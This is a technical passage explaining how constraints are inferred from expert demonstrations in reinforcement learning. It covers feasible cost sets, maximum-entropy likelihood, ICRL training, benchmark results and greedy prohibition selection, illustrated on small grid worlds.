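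The policy specifies what the expert would do in every state, so it reveals more than a few recorded routes do. On the nine-cell grid, the route over the top didn't show whether the bottom row was open, but the expert's action in the bottom-left cell would. If the row were open, the expert would go along the bottom and up to the goal in three steps. If the bottom-middle cell were forbidden, it would go back up and over the top, which takes five steps. In the examples below, the bottom row is open.

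### What a refused action would have earned

Let $V^r(s)$ be the expected discounted reward that the expert collects from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q^r(s,a)$ be the same total for an agent that takes action $a$ once and then does what the expert would do. The reward advantage of the action is the difference:

$$A^r(s,a) = Q^r(s,a) - V^r(s).$$

On the grid, with a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's four steps over the top have a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = −3.439. Stepping right into the centre and then on to the goal has a return of −1.9, so the first step has an advantage of 1.539. Stepping down from the start also leads to the goal in four steps, so its advantage is 0. Stepping back down to the start from the top-left cell, instead of carrying on, has an advantage of −1.385.

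Define $V^c$ and $Q^c$ in the same way for costs, again with the expert's policy. According to Yue, Li and Liu, a cost function belongs to the feasible cost set if it meets these conditions in every state:

- If the expert sometimes takes the action, then $Q^c(s,a) = V^c(s)$.
- If the expert never takes the action and its reward advantage is positive, then $Q^c(s,a) > V^c(s)$.
- If the expert never takes the action and its reward advantage is zero or negative, then $Q^c(s,a) \leq V^c(s)$.

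The inference depends on the condition on better-rewarded actions. An expert that could get more reward at no extra cost would do so, so any action that would have brought more reward must have a higher cost.

Under a hard constraint the expert never incurs a cost, so $V^c$ is zero and every action with a positive advantage must itself have a positive cost. Here the agent changes one action and then follows the expert, whose behaviour is assumed to be safe from any state, so any cost must come from the changed action. Chou and colleagues could infer less from a long trajectory that beat the expert's, which showed only that one of several cells was forbidden. Forbidding every action with a positive advantage is also enough to explain the expert, because a policy that uses only the remaining actions can't earn more than the expert does.

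### Soft limits need a particular kind of expert

Under a soft limit, an expert that passes up a higher-reward action must have used its whole budget. If it had any budget left, it could take that action with some small probability, earn more reward on average and stay within the limit.

This argument suggests that an optimal expert will often mix its actions, like the agent in the first section that tossed a coin between the centre and the top route to stay within a limit of 0.45. Yue, Li and Liu nevertheless assume that an expert under a soft limit is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state. They need this assumption because the true cost function can otherwise fail the condition that every action the expert takes costs the same. It fails for the coin-tossing agent, whose two first moves have expected costs of 0.9 and 0, while $V^c$ is 0.45.

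Even with a deterministic expert, the conditions are too weak for a soft limit, because they test only one changed action at a time. Suppose an expert makes one choice under a cost limit of 1. It picks an action with reward 0 and cost 1 over one with reward 1 and cost 2 and another with reward −0.1 and cost 0. These costs meet all the conditions. But tossing a coin between the two rejected actions gives an average cost of 1, which is allowed, and an average reward of 0.45, so the expert's choice was not optimal. Ruling out such cases also requires a single exchange rate between reward and cost at which no action beats the expert's. No rate works here, because the first rejected action requires at least 1 unit of reward per unit of cost and the second requires at most 0.1. Hard constraints don't have this problem, because a lower cost elsewhere can't make up for a forbidden step.

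### The explicit formula

Yue, Li and Liu also write the set as a formula that generates its members:

$$c = A^r\zeta + (E - \gamma P)V^c.$$

For a single state-action pair, this is

$$c(s,a) = A^r(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a) + V^c(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^c(s').$$

The operator $E$ copies the value of a state to each of its actions, and $P$ averages the values of the states that an action may lead to. The factor $\zeta(s,a)$ converts reward advantage into cost and can differ between state-action pairs. It is never negative and must be positive wherever the advantage is positive, because otherwise the better-rewarded action would cost no more than the expert's. Costs must also lie between zero and some maximum, $C_{\max}$.

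With a hard constraint $V^c$ is zero, and only the first term remains. For the three moves on the grid it gives:

| Move | Reward advantage | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, right into the centre | 1.539 | $1.539\,\zeta$ | any positive number up to the maximum |
| From the start, down to the bottom-left | 0 | $0\cdot\zeta$ | 0 |
| From the top-left, back down to the start | −1.385 | $-1.385\,\zeta$ | 0, since costs can't be negative |

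The demonstrations show that the first move has a cost, but not how large the cost is. For a hard constraint the size doesn't matter, because a cost of 0.01 rules out a move just as a cost of 100 does.

Under a soft limit, the size of a cost does matter once anything changes. In their companion paper on transfer, Yue and colleagues describe a state with a true cost of 1 on the shortest route to a goal. The limit is 0.8, leaving out a discount that applies equally to every figure. A learner might infer a cost of 0.85 for the state, which is also over the limit and so explains the expert's detour just as well. In a new environment, the move towards the state succeeds only nine times in ten. The true expected cost of the short route is now 0.9, still over the limit, but the learner calculates 0.765 and takes the short route.

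A change in the reward alone is less dangerous. Yue and colleagues raised the reward at a grid's target from 1 to 2 under a soft limit. The inferred cost function stayed safe throughout, but a penalty added to the reward became unsafe when the target's reward reached 1.6.

### Moving costs along the route

The second part of the formula, $(E-\gamma P)V^c$, is a potential shaping term. It changes the costs of individual steps without changing how policies compare. Along a route through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ it adds up to

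$$[V^c(s_0)-\gamma V^c(s_1)] + \gamma\,[V^c(s_1)-\gamma V^c(s_2)] + \dots = V^c(s_0),$$

because everything after the first value cancels. Every route from the same starting state therefore gets the same extra total, whatever values the other states have.

Suppose the limit on the grid is 0.9, so $V^c$ at the start must be 0.9. If $V^c$ is also 0.9 in every other cell, the shaping term adds 0.09 to every step, including steps spent waiting at the goal. If $V^c$ is 1 in every other cell, leaving the start adds nothing and each later step adds 0.1, as long as the agent doesn't return to the start. Both versions give the expert a total cost of 0.9, and no demonstration in this environment could distinguish them.

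The two versions are equivalent only under the dynamics $P$ that appear in the formula. If the start cell becomes slippery, so that each attempt to leave it fails half the time, the version with equal costs still adds up to 0.9. The other version adds up to about 0.82, because the agent incurs no cost while it is stuck. An agent planning with that version would calculate that it had 0.08 of its budget left. Yue and colleagues' theorem on how well cost functions transfer requires the old and new dynamics to have similar sets of possible shaping terms, partly to avoid such effects.

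### Where minimality enters

The zero-cost condition on actions that would have earned no more reward does not follow from the expert's optimality. An expert has no reason to take such an action even if its cost is zero, so under a hard constraint any cost on it is consistent with what the expert does. Yue, Li and Liu acknowledge this in their proof, and set the cost to zero because they define the feasible set as minimal, containing only the costs needed to explain the expert. Without minimality, the costs of these actions would also be unconstrained, and the set would include cost functions that ban every action the expert never takes.

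Yue and colleagues keep the same conditions in the companion paper, but its definition of a feasible cost function leaves out minimality, so the definition admits many more cost functions than the conditions do.

Minimality can exclude the true cost function. Suppose the true rule on the grid is to keep out of the centre, whichever side one enters from. From the top-middle cell, going down through the centre and then right reaches the goal in two steps, the same number as the expert's route. Stepping down therefore has no advantage, so its cost must be zero, and the same is true of stepping up from the bottom-middle cell. The only banned move into the centre is the one from the start. If the next job is to carry something from the top-middle cell to the bottom-middle, an agent that uses this cost function will walk through the forbidden cell.

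A learner that knew the constraint applied to cells would not make this mistake, because banning one way into the centre would mean banning every way in. An assumption about the form of the constraint lets the learner decide cases that the expert's behaviour leaves open, as it did when Chou and colleagues fitted boxes to obstacles.

### Equally good alternatives

Actions that earn the same as the expert's are a harder case, and Yue, Li and Liu's informal explanation of them conflicts with their formal conditions. They corrected the explanation on a later conference poster, writing that a policy that earns no more than the expert's may or may not break the constraint.

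Treating a tied action as forbidden because the expert never takes it makes sense only if the expert would otherwise take every permitted best action some of the time. An expert that tossed a fair coin between the top and bottom routes on the grid would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of going over the top ten times in a row. A maximum-entropy expert also gives every permitted route some probability. But a deterministic expert takes only one of the tied actions, even when all of them are permitted. Yue, Li and Liu assume a deterministic expert for soft limits.

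If the learner knows only that the expert's policy is optimal, it can't tell whether an action the expert passed over for an equally good one is forbidden. The formal conditions set that action's cost to zero, which treats it as allowed. On the grid, stepping down from the start gets a cost of zero whether or not the expert had a reason to avoid it. More accurately, the action is undecided, and it counts as allowed only because of minimality.

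### What estimation errors do to the set

In practice the learner has to estimate both the dynamics and the expert's policy. Yue, Li and Liu do this by counting how often each action led to each next state, and how often the expert chose each action. Write $\hat P$, $\hat A^r$ and $\hat c$ for the estimated dynamics, advantage and cost. For every cost function $c$ in the true set, they prove that the estimated set contains a $\hat c$ for which

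$$|c-\hat c| \leq \gamma\,|(P-\hat P)V^c| + |A^r-\hat A^r|\,\zeta.$$

The first term arises because errors in the estimated dynamics make the shaping part of the formula slightly wrong. The second comes from misjudging how much the refused actions would have earned. Errors in the dynamics and in the expert's policy both contribute to it, because the advantage depends on where an action leads and on what the expert would do next. The same misjudgement makes the second term larger where $\zeta$, the penalty per unit of advantage, is larger.

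For a hard constraint, only the second term remains, and an error in the size of a cost does no harm if the learner gets the sign of the advantage right. On the grid, the estimated advantage of entering the centre could be off by as much as 1.5 and the learner would still ban the move. The advantage of going down from the start is exactly zero, so any overestimate makes it look like a better action that the expert refused, and the learner bans it. Estimation errors therefore do the most damage at ties, and errors in the assumed reward would have the same effect.

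Yue, Li and Liu require that, with high probability, every cost function in the true set has a close counterpart in the estimated set, and every cost function in the estimated set has a close counterpart in the true set. Without the second condition, a learner could succeed by returning a set containing almost every cost function. Two cost functions are "close" if their expected discounted costs differ by at most a tolerance $\tau$.

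If the learner can sample any state-action pair on demand, an upper bound on the number of samples it needs, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

$$\frac{C_{\max}^2\,R_{\max}^2\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\tau^2\,A_{\min}^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $A_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest advantage that is not zero. Halving the tolerance quadruples the bound. So does halving $A_{\min}$, since an action that is only slightly better than the expert's is hard to distinguish from one that is slightly worse. If everything else stays the same, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by a million. Yue, Li and Liu leave lower bounds to future work, so it isn't clear that a learner really needs this many samples.

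### Choosing where to look

A robot usually can't sample whichever state it wants on demand, because it has to travel there from its starting point. Yue, Li and Liu propose two ways to decide where it should go. One of them, BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction), treats the remaining uncertainty about the cost of each state-action pair as a reward and plans a route that collects as much of it as possible. BEAR has essentially the same sample bound as sampling on demand.

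BEAR explores even states that no sensible policy would visit. Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE) uses the same measure of uncertainty but considers only policies that might still be optimal. Their estimated cost must be close to the lowest achievable. Their estimated reward must also be high, because a constraint affects the expert only where breaking it would increase reward. PCSE's bound is no better than BEAR's in the worst case, but it can be much lower when violations have a far higher cost than safe behaviour.

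Both methods require an expert who can say what to do in any state the learner reaches. They also send the learner into states it has not yet learned are forbidden, so they suit a simulator better than a real vehicle.

Yue, Li and Liu compared the two methods with four standard exploration strategies, including random exploration, on four grids of 49 cells. The agent could move in eight directions, and each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. Over five runs with different random seeds, PCSE needed the fewest samples, and all six strategies ended with similar performance. PCSE also inferred a constraint in a continuous maze 5 m across, which had a forbidden square 1 m on each side and noise in the agent's observed position.

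The learned policies approached the expert's reward and cost on all four grids, but on two of them the inferred constraint never fully matched the true one. Yue, Li and Liu's overlap score, which equals 1 when the two constraints are identical, levelled off below 1 on these grids. The learner had found only the forbidden cells that kept the expert from a higher reward. Entering the others would have gained the expert nothing, so they had no effect on its behaviour. More samples could not have revealed them, because samples only make the estimates of $P$ and $\pi^E$ more accurate, and even perfect estimates do not determine which cost function in the feasible set is the true one.

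### Keeping several constraints

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, point out that even if a learner finds the minimal constraint, it is not guaranteed to be the one the expert obeyed. They therefore build a varied collection of constraints that all explain the demonstrations, and the people who deploy a system can choose among them using what they know about the setting.

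The main difficulty is that testing whether a candidate constraint explains the expert normally means training a new policy under it. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with a diffusion model, a neural network that produces trajectories by removing noise step by step. They train it once on recorded behaviour. To test a candidate, they steer the model towards high reward and low cost, then compare the resulting trajectories with the expert's. If the candidate passes, they add it to the collection and look for another that gives different costs to the same state-action pairs.

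The method found more accurate and more varied constraints than the baseline methods on navigation, locomotion and driving tasks. The collection is still only a sample of the constraints that fit the demonstrations. The search also rewards candidates for permitting more state-action pairs, so a constraint that forbids many of them may be missing even if it is the one the expert obeyed.

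## Why maximum-likelihood training forbids what the expert never did

Most methods return a single constraint instead of a collection. A common way to choose one is maximum likelihood, which picks the constraint that would have made the demonstrations most probable. This requires a model of how the expert chooses, including between equally good routes. For environments where each action has only one possible outcome, the survey by Liu and colleagues lists the maximum-entropy model among the most studied approaches.

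### The maximum-entropy likelihood

A maximum-entropy expert takes every permitted trajectory some of the time and takes better ones more often. If $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$, the probability that the expert takes it under constraint $C$ is

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\ \text{permitted by}\ C} e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

as long as $C$ permits $\xi$. A forbidden trajectory has probability zero. The sum $Z(C)$ covers all permitted trajectories up to some maximum length and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ describes how closely the expert pursues the reward. At $\beta=0$ the expert picks permitted trajectories at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always taking one of the best. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable whatever $\beta$ is.

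For $n$ independent demonstrations the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}\cdots e^{\beta R(\xi_n)}}{Z(C)^n}.$$

The numerator is the same for every constraint that permits all the demonstrations, so the learner can raise the likelihood only by making $Z(C)$ smaller. Every term in $Z(C)$ is positive, and a new prohibition can remove terms but never add them. If no demonstration violates the prohibition, it raises the likelihood when it rules out a trajectory that was previously possible, and otherwise leaves the likelihood unchanged. Scobee and Sastry conclude that if the learner may choose any set of state-action pairs, the best choice is always to forbid every pair that does not appear in the demonstrations.

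The likelihood is still useful for ranking prohibitions. Scobee and Sastry show that the gain in likelihood from a prohibition depends on how often an unconstrained expert would have taken the trajectories it removes. The gain is large if the expert would have taken them often and slight if the expert would hardly ever have taken them. But the formula contains no penalty to offset even a slight gain.

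### Five demonstrations on the grid

Suppose the expert on the nine-cell grid must reach the goal within four steps and $\beta=1$. With nothing forbidden, 12 routes are possible. The direct route takes two steps and has weight $e^{-2}$. The other 11 take four steps and have weight $e^{-4}$ each. They are the top route, the bottom route and nine indirect routes through the centre. The top route therefore has probability $1/(e^2+11)$, or about 0.054.

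If the centre is forbidden, only the top and bottom routes remain. They have the same reward, so each has probability one half, and $n$ demonstrations of the top route have probability $2^{-n}$. If at least one bottom cell is also forbidden, only the top route remains, and its probability is 1.

| Forbidden cells | Possible routes | Probability of the top route | Probability of five top routes in a row |
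|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.054 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| Centre only | 2 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| Centre and at least one bottom cell (seven sets) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the learner assumed only that the expert was optimal, all eight sets that forbid the centre and fit the demonstrations were equally acceptable. But the minimal constraint has the lowest likelihood of the eight. The other seven tie, because blocking the bottom route in one place removes the same single trajectory as blocking it in three.

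A longer time limit breaks some of these ties in favour of forbidding more. Suppose the expert may take up to six steps, and the centre and bottom-middle cells are forbidden. The expert could step down to the bottom-left cell, come back and then go over the top. A maximum-entropy expert with $\beta=1$ would make this pointless detour in about 9% of runs. Forbidding the bottom-left cell as well rules out this detour and raises the probability of the plain top route from 0.65 to 0.71. After 50 demonstrations of the top route, the forbidden set that includes the bottom-left cell has about 99 times the likelihood of the set that leaves it out.

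The remaining 0.29 of the probability belongs to routes that turn back somewhere along the top row. A learner that can only forbid whole cells can't remove these routes, because the expert used all of their cells. A learner that can forbid state-action pairs can also ban every backward step, which leaves the demonstrated top route as the only one permitted, with a probability of exactly 1.

### When an absence is evidence

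The factor of 32 in the table holds only if the expert chooses at random between equally good routes. If the expert always turns left out of habit, the five demonstrations have a probability of 1 under all eight sets and are no evidence about the bottom row. Suppose instead there is a one-in-ten chance that the expert follows a fixed habit, equally likely to be the top or the bottom. With the bottom open, any number of top routes in a row then has a probability of at least 0.05, so the demonstrations can never favour a blocked bottom row by more than 20 to 1. Recording five different people once each would be more informative than recording one person five times, since their habits would probably differ.

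The detour to the bottom-left cell involves a different mistake. The learner's model set $\beta$ to 1, which implies that the expert would sometimes take detours, so the learner inferred a constraint from their absence. With $\beta=5$, the detour would occur less than once in 20,000 runs, and its absence from 50 demonstrations would be almost no evidence of a constraint. Changing $\beta$ would not break the tie between the top and bottom routes, because they stay equally probable at every value.

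This mistake is more likely when every demonstration starts in the same place. The expert had no reason to visit the bottom-left cell because every demonstration started in the cell above it, and whoever collected the data chose that starting point. One demonstration that started in the bottom-left cell would prove it safe.

The formula also assumes that the expert can choose its whole trajectory, which is exactly true only if the outcome of every action is certain. On a slippery floor, a lucky slide towards the goal would count as the expert's choice. Scobee and Sastry consider the formula a fair approximation when chance has little effect on the expert's behaviour, and leave the general case to a version of the model that separates the expert's choices from chance.

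### Training a network to recognise what is forbidden

A learner can add up all the routes on a small grid, but not all the trajectories of a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 113 dimensions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) made the method work in such settings by training a neural network to represent the constraint. The network gives each state-action pair a feasibility $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The feasibility of a trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\xi)$, is the product of the feasibilities of its steps. This product replaces the yes-or-no test of whether the constraint permits the trajectory, so the likelihood becomes a smooth function of $\theta$, and the learner can increase it by adjusting the weights in small steps.

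Training alternates between a policy and the network. In the policy step, the learner looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\xi)]+\frac{1}{\beta}H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[1-\zeta_\theta(\xi)]\leq\alpha.$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ increases as the policy's behaviour becomes more varied. Including it makes the solution a maximum-entropy expert for the current constraint, which the likelihood formula requires. The limit $\alpha$ is slightly above zero because the network's output never quite reaches 1, so no policy could meet a limit of exactly zero. In practice, the learner enforces the limit through a penalty, which it raises during training when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers when the policy is below it.

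In the constraint step, the learner compares trajectories from this policy with the expert's and changes the network's weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi)\big],$$

where $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ are the demonstrations. The first term raises the feasibility of what the expert did. The second lowers the feasibility of what the learner did, and comes from the sum $Z$ in the likelihood. Where the expert and the learner behave alike, the two terms cancel.

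Training a new policy after every small change to the network would take too long, so Anwar and colleagues reuse trajectories from an older policy for several updates. They correct for this with importance weights, which are the ratio of a step's current feasibility rating to its rating when the policy was trained. If the rating was 0.8 then and is 0.4 now, the step counts half. The correction becomes less reliable as the difference between the old and new policies grows, so the learner estimates a bound on that difference. Once the bound passes a threshold, the learner stops reusing the old trajectories and trains a new policy. In tests on a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, both the weights and the early stopping were important to the results.

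### Where the pull towards forbidding more comes in

Once the centre of the grid is forbidden, the learner, which maximises entropy, takes the bottom route in half its runs. The expert never visits the three cells on that route, so the gradient in the constraint step lowers the feasibility of all three. If they start with equal values, they fall together. When each has dropped to 0.1, the bottom route has a feasibility of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the probability of the top route is 0.999. The seven sets of forbidden cells that block the bottom route all have the same likelihood, but gradient training moves towards the largest of them because it lowers the feasibility of every cell on the unused route at once.

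The push weakens as the learner takes the bottom route less often, but it never reverses, because no demonstration takes that route. Without the entropy term, a learner that happened to settle on the top route would match the expert immediately, and training would end with the bottom row still permitted.

Kim and colleagues argue in general terms that a learner with an entropy bonus gives some probability to every state it can reach, provided it can represent any policy. The training step that finds differences between learner and expert can then improve its objective by forbidding every state the expert did not visit.

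If neither the expert nor the learner visits a state, that state contributes nothing to the gradient. Its feasibility then depends on how the network generalises from other states, so it may be high or low for reasons unrelated to the constraint. Anwar and colleagues try to keep the learned constraint from forbidding too much by adding a penalty for low feasibility.

Multiplying the values of all the steps makes the result even stricter. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that a single doubtful step can make a whole trajectory count as unsafe, which may lead to very conservative behaviour. A long trajectory can count as unsafe even without a doubtful step. If the network outputs 0.99 for each of 100 steps, the trajectory's feasibility is only 0.37.

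Some users may prefer a constraint that is too wide to one that is too narrow. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. Its network estimates a range of possible feasibility values for each trajectory, and the learner uses a value near the bottom of the range. With few demonstrations the range is wide, so the constraint is very strict and the policy gets little reward. The constraint can loosen as demonstrations accumulate, so a user who finds the reward too low knows to collect more data. Plain maximum likelihood can instead tighten the constraint as demonstrations accumulate, because each further demonstration of the top route halves the likelihood that the bottom row is open.

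### What the first benchmark measured

Early papers on constraint inference each used their own test environments, which made the methods hard to compare. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built a common set in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In five of the environments, a simulated robot must not move beyond a certain point. Two more use 3,041 scenes from recordings of German motorway traffic, and a car must stay below 40 m/s in one and at least 20 m from other vehicles in the other. Nobody knows exactly which constraints the recorded drivers obeyed, so the demonstrations come from artificial agents trained with the true constraint. The limits were tight enough that an agent unaware of them would tend to break them for more reward.

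The benchmark has two measures. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the learned policy breaks the true constraint, and the feasible reward is what the policy collects before its first violation. Liu and colleagues compared four methods:

- GACL, which they adapted from adversarial imitation learning
- BC2L, a classifier that separates the expert's steps from the learner's
- MECL, the maximum-entropy method described above
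- VICRL, a variant of MECL that learns a probability distribution over constraints

Each entry in the table gives the feasible reward, then the violation rate.

| Environment | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,478; 0% | 870; 47% | 3,025; 40% | 3,806; 0% |
| Ant | 7,214; 0% | 11,956; 0% | 8,546; 0% | 13,670; 2% |
| Pendulum | 0.85; 100% | 5.73; 58% | 1.02; 73% | 6.64; 39% |
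| Walker | 28; 0% | 49; 0% | 127; 19% | 93; 7% |
| Swimmer | 578; 42% | 142; 84% | 64; 88% | 191; 59% |
| Motorway, speed limit | −19; 14% | −0.3; 33% | 1.0; 31% | −0.9; 24% |
| Motorway, distance | −17; 19% | 3.8; 33% | 2.2; 41% | 4.6; 31% |

VICRL did best overall, but no method was best everywhere, and violation rates above 30% were common. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Many of them reflect constraints that were too narrow, or policies that violated them. Although maximum-likelihood training tends in theory to forbid too much, a network trained on limited data may still fail to forbid what it should.

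Papadopoulos and Vouros later trained ICRL (the method of Anwar and colleagues) and VICRL on 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, and the methods again constrained sometimes too much and sometimes too little. In a task where a car has to press buttons, VICRL had an average safety cost of 35, compared with about 430 for the same kind of learner without a constraint, but its reward was −14, compared with +14 for the human. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute this to over-constraining. In a simpler navigation task, VICRL's safety cost of 63 was no better than an unconstrained learner's 57. In a third task, which required staying inside a boundary, VICRL matched the human's reward with a safety cost of only 5.

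A constraint that is too broad should produce low reward and few violations, but that pattern is only weak evidence of one. On the benchmark's Walker task, GACL and BC2L never broke the constraint and earned less than MECL and VICRL. The constraints they learned may have forbidden too much, or the robot may have fallen over early, which ends the run.

### Why good scores can hide an over-wide constraint

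High reward and few violations don't rule out an over-wide constraint either. Suppose $C$ is the true hard constraint and the expert is optimal under it. Let $\hat C$ be any wider constraint that still permits everything the expert does. The best policy under $\hat C$ earns at least as much as the expert, because the expert's policy is available. Since $C$ permits everything that $\hat C$ permits, this policy also never violates $C$ and can't earn more than the expert. On the training task, reward and violations are therefore the same for $\hat C$ as for $C$, even if $\hat C$ forbids everything the expert never did.

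The two measures can detect a constraint that forbids too little, because the policy then takes a forbidden shortcut, and one that blocks the expert's own behaviour, because the reward drops. They can't detect unnecessary prohibitions elsewhere, and such prohibitions may even improve the scores. Liu and colleagues found that adding moderate random noise to the robots' movements lowered the violation rate of some methods, and they attribute this to the noise producing stricter constraints.

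The benchmark includes four 49-cell grids on which one can compare the inferred constraint directly with the true one. Most methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but the constraints they inferred were very different from the true ones. In most cases, the inferred constraints forbade more cells than the true ones did.

Anwar and colleagues exposed the same problem by changing the task. They trained on Ant, a four-legged robot that may not move more than 3 units behind its starting point. Their own method and a baseline similar to GACL both matched the expert's performance. They then used the learned constraints to train two other robots, a simple one that moves in a circle and a version of Ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraints from their own method allowed expert-level performance. With the baseline's constraint, the new robots never broke the rule, but they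 earned less reward than robots trained to ignore it, even though those robots' runs ended when they broke it. Scores on the original task had not shown this difference. For the transfer to the circling robot, the constraint networks could use only Ant's position, which also reduced the number of irrelevant things they could learn to forbid.

A more direct test is to measure how well the inferred forbidden region overlaps the true one. Zhang and colleagues do this in four simulated mazes by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover, so an overlap of 1 means the regions are identical. Their method averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for the best earlier method they tested. But methods score positions on different scales, so Zhang and colleagues count each method's highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden. The comparison therefore tests whether a method puts the forbidden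 region in the right place, but not whether it forbids too much overall, because every method forbids the same amount.

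## Penalties and priors that favour small constraints

Adding a prohibition that the demonstrations obey never lowers their likelihood, so a learner that only maximises likelihood can forbid too much. The usual remedy is to choose the smallest constraint that explains the data. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes this as forbidding only the state-action pairs that are critical for explaining the expert's behaviour. On the nine-cell grid, the smallest constraint forbids the centre and leaves the bottom row open.

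A set of four forbidden cells explains the top route as well as a set of one does, so the demonstrations alone do not favour the smaller set. Preferring it depends on the learner's assumption, made before seeing any data, that most things are allowed. This assumption is reasonable in an office, where most of the floor is safe to walk on, but less reasonable on a glacier, where a guide may keep to a known route because much of the ice on either side is dangerous.

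The smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations can be wrong even in simple cases. On the 25-cell grid of Chou and colleagues, four demonstrations left two cells in doubt and showed that at least one of them was forbidden. Two constraints tie for smallest, each forbidding only one of these cells, and both are wrong because the obstacle covered the two cells.

Which constraint is smallest also depends on how size is measured. Suppose a model of a car has a separate state for each whole-number speed up to 500 km/h, and the car can gain at most 4 km/h per time step. Forbidding the four speeds from 101 to 104 would explain why a driver never exceeds 100, since the car can't jump over them. A rule against "more than 100 km/h" forbids 400 speeds, but it is a single rule. A learner that counts states selects the four-speed constraint, which would let a car that joins the road at 130 stay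 at that speed.

The opposite error to forbidding too much is permitting a dangerous state because no demonstration tested it, and how much this matters depends on the next task. Going from the bottom-left cell of the nine-cell grid to the bottom-right takes two steps through the bottom-middle cell and six round by the top. If the bottom-middle cell is forbidden with probability $p$, and entering a forbidden cell is as bad as $D$ extra steps, the detour is worth taking when $pD > 4$. At $p = 0.05$, the robot should risk a wet carpet with $D = 20$, but not a stairwell with $D = 10{,}000$. A learner that reports only the smallest constraint discards $p$, which is needed to make this decision.

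### Adding one prohibition at a time

Scobee and Sastry discuss three ways to keep a learner from forbidding everything it has not seen. An engineer can supply a library of plausible constraints, the learner can subtract a penalty for size, or it can start with nothing forbidden and add small prohibitions one by one. They use the third. With a size penalty, the learner would have to compare all combinations of prohibitions, and the number of combinations doubles with every extra state, action or feature. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes a size penalty in the method's objective, but the original has none.

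Each candidate prohibition bans one state, one action wherever the agent might take it, or one feature, which is a property that several state-action pairs may share. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Work out how a maximum-entropy expert would behave under the prohibitions chosen so far.
2. For each candidate, calculate the share of that expert's trajectories that would break it at least once.
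3. Discard every candidate that a demonstration breaks.
4. Add the remaining candidate with the largest share.

The standard algorithm for maximum-entropy experts calculates the average number of times a trajectory visits a state. Scobee and Sastry had to modify it because a single violation of a prohibition rules out a trajectory, and further violations have no additional effect.

On the nine-cell grid, with a limit of four steps and $\beta = 1$, the demonstrated top route rules out five of the nine cells as candidates. The other four have these shares:

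| Candidate | Nothing forbidden yet | Centre already forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 89% | – |
| Bottom-left | 16% | 50% |
| Bottom-middle | 22% | 50% |
| Bottom-right | 11% | 50% |

The algorithm therefore forbids the centre first. Whether it then forbids a bottom cell depends on the stopping rule. This rule uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the demonstrated one. The algorithm stops when forbidding the best remaining candidate would reduce this divergence by no more than a threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set to 0.1 in their main examples.

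If a candidate removes a share $m$ of the trajectories expected so far, each remaining trajectory becomes $1/(1-m)$ times as probable, and the divergence falls by $-\ln(1-m)$. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm therefore adds a candidate only if it removes more than 9.5% of the trajectories still expected. Forbidding the centre reduces the divergence by 2.22, and then forbidding a bottom cell reduces it by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Both reductions are well above 0.1, so the algorithm forbids the centre and one bottom cell, which it picks arbitrarily because the three are tied. It then stops because only the top route is left.

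It would do the same after a single demonstration. Scobee and Sastry chose KL divergence because it depends on the distribution of the demonstrated trajectories, not their number. But one trip over the top is much weaker evidence about the bottom row than a hundred trips, and this stopping rule doesn't account for the difference.

### How well the greedy method does

Choosing the best candidate at each step does not always produce the best combination. Suppose candidates B and C each remove 40% of the expected trajectories, with no overlap. Candidate A removes 50%: half of B's, half of C's and another 10% that neither removes. The algorithm takes A first and then B or C, which removes 70% in total, while B and C together would have removed 80%.

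Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on this loss by treating the task as a maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a fixed number of sets to cover as much as possible. After $i$ additions, the share of trajectories removed is at least

$$1-\Big(\frac{i-1}{i}\Big)^{i}$$

of the most that any $i$ candidates could remove. This fraction is 1 for one addition, 0.75 for two and about 0.70 for three, and it never falls below 0.63. The guarantee is about how much unseen behaviour the chosen prohibitions remove. It doesn't make them true, and a set of false prohibitions can meet it perfectly well.

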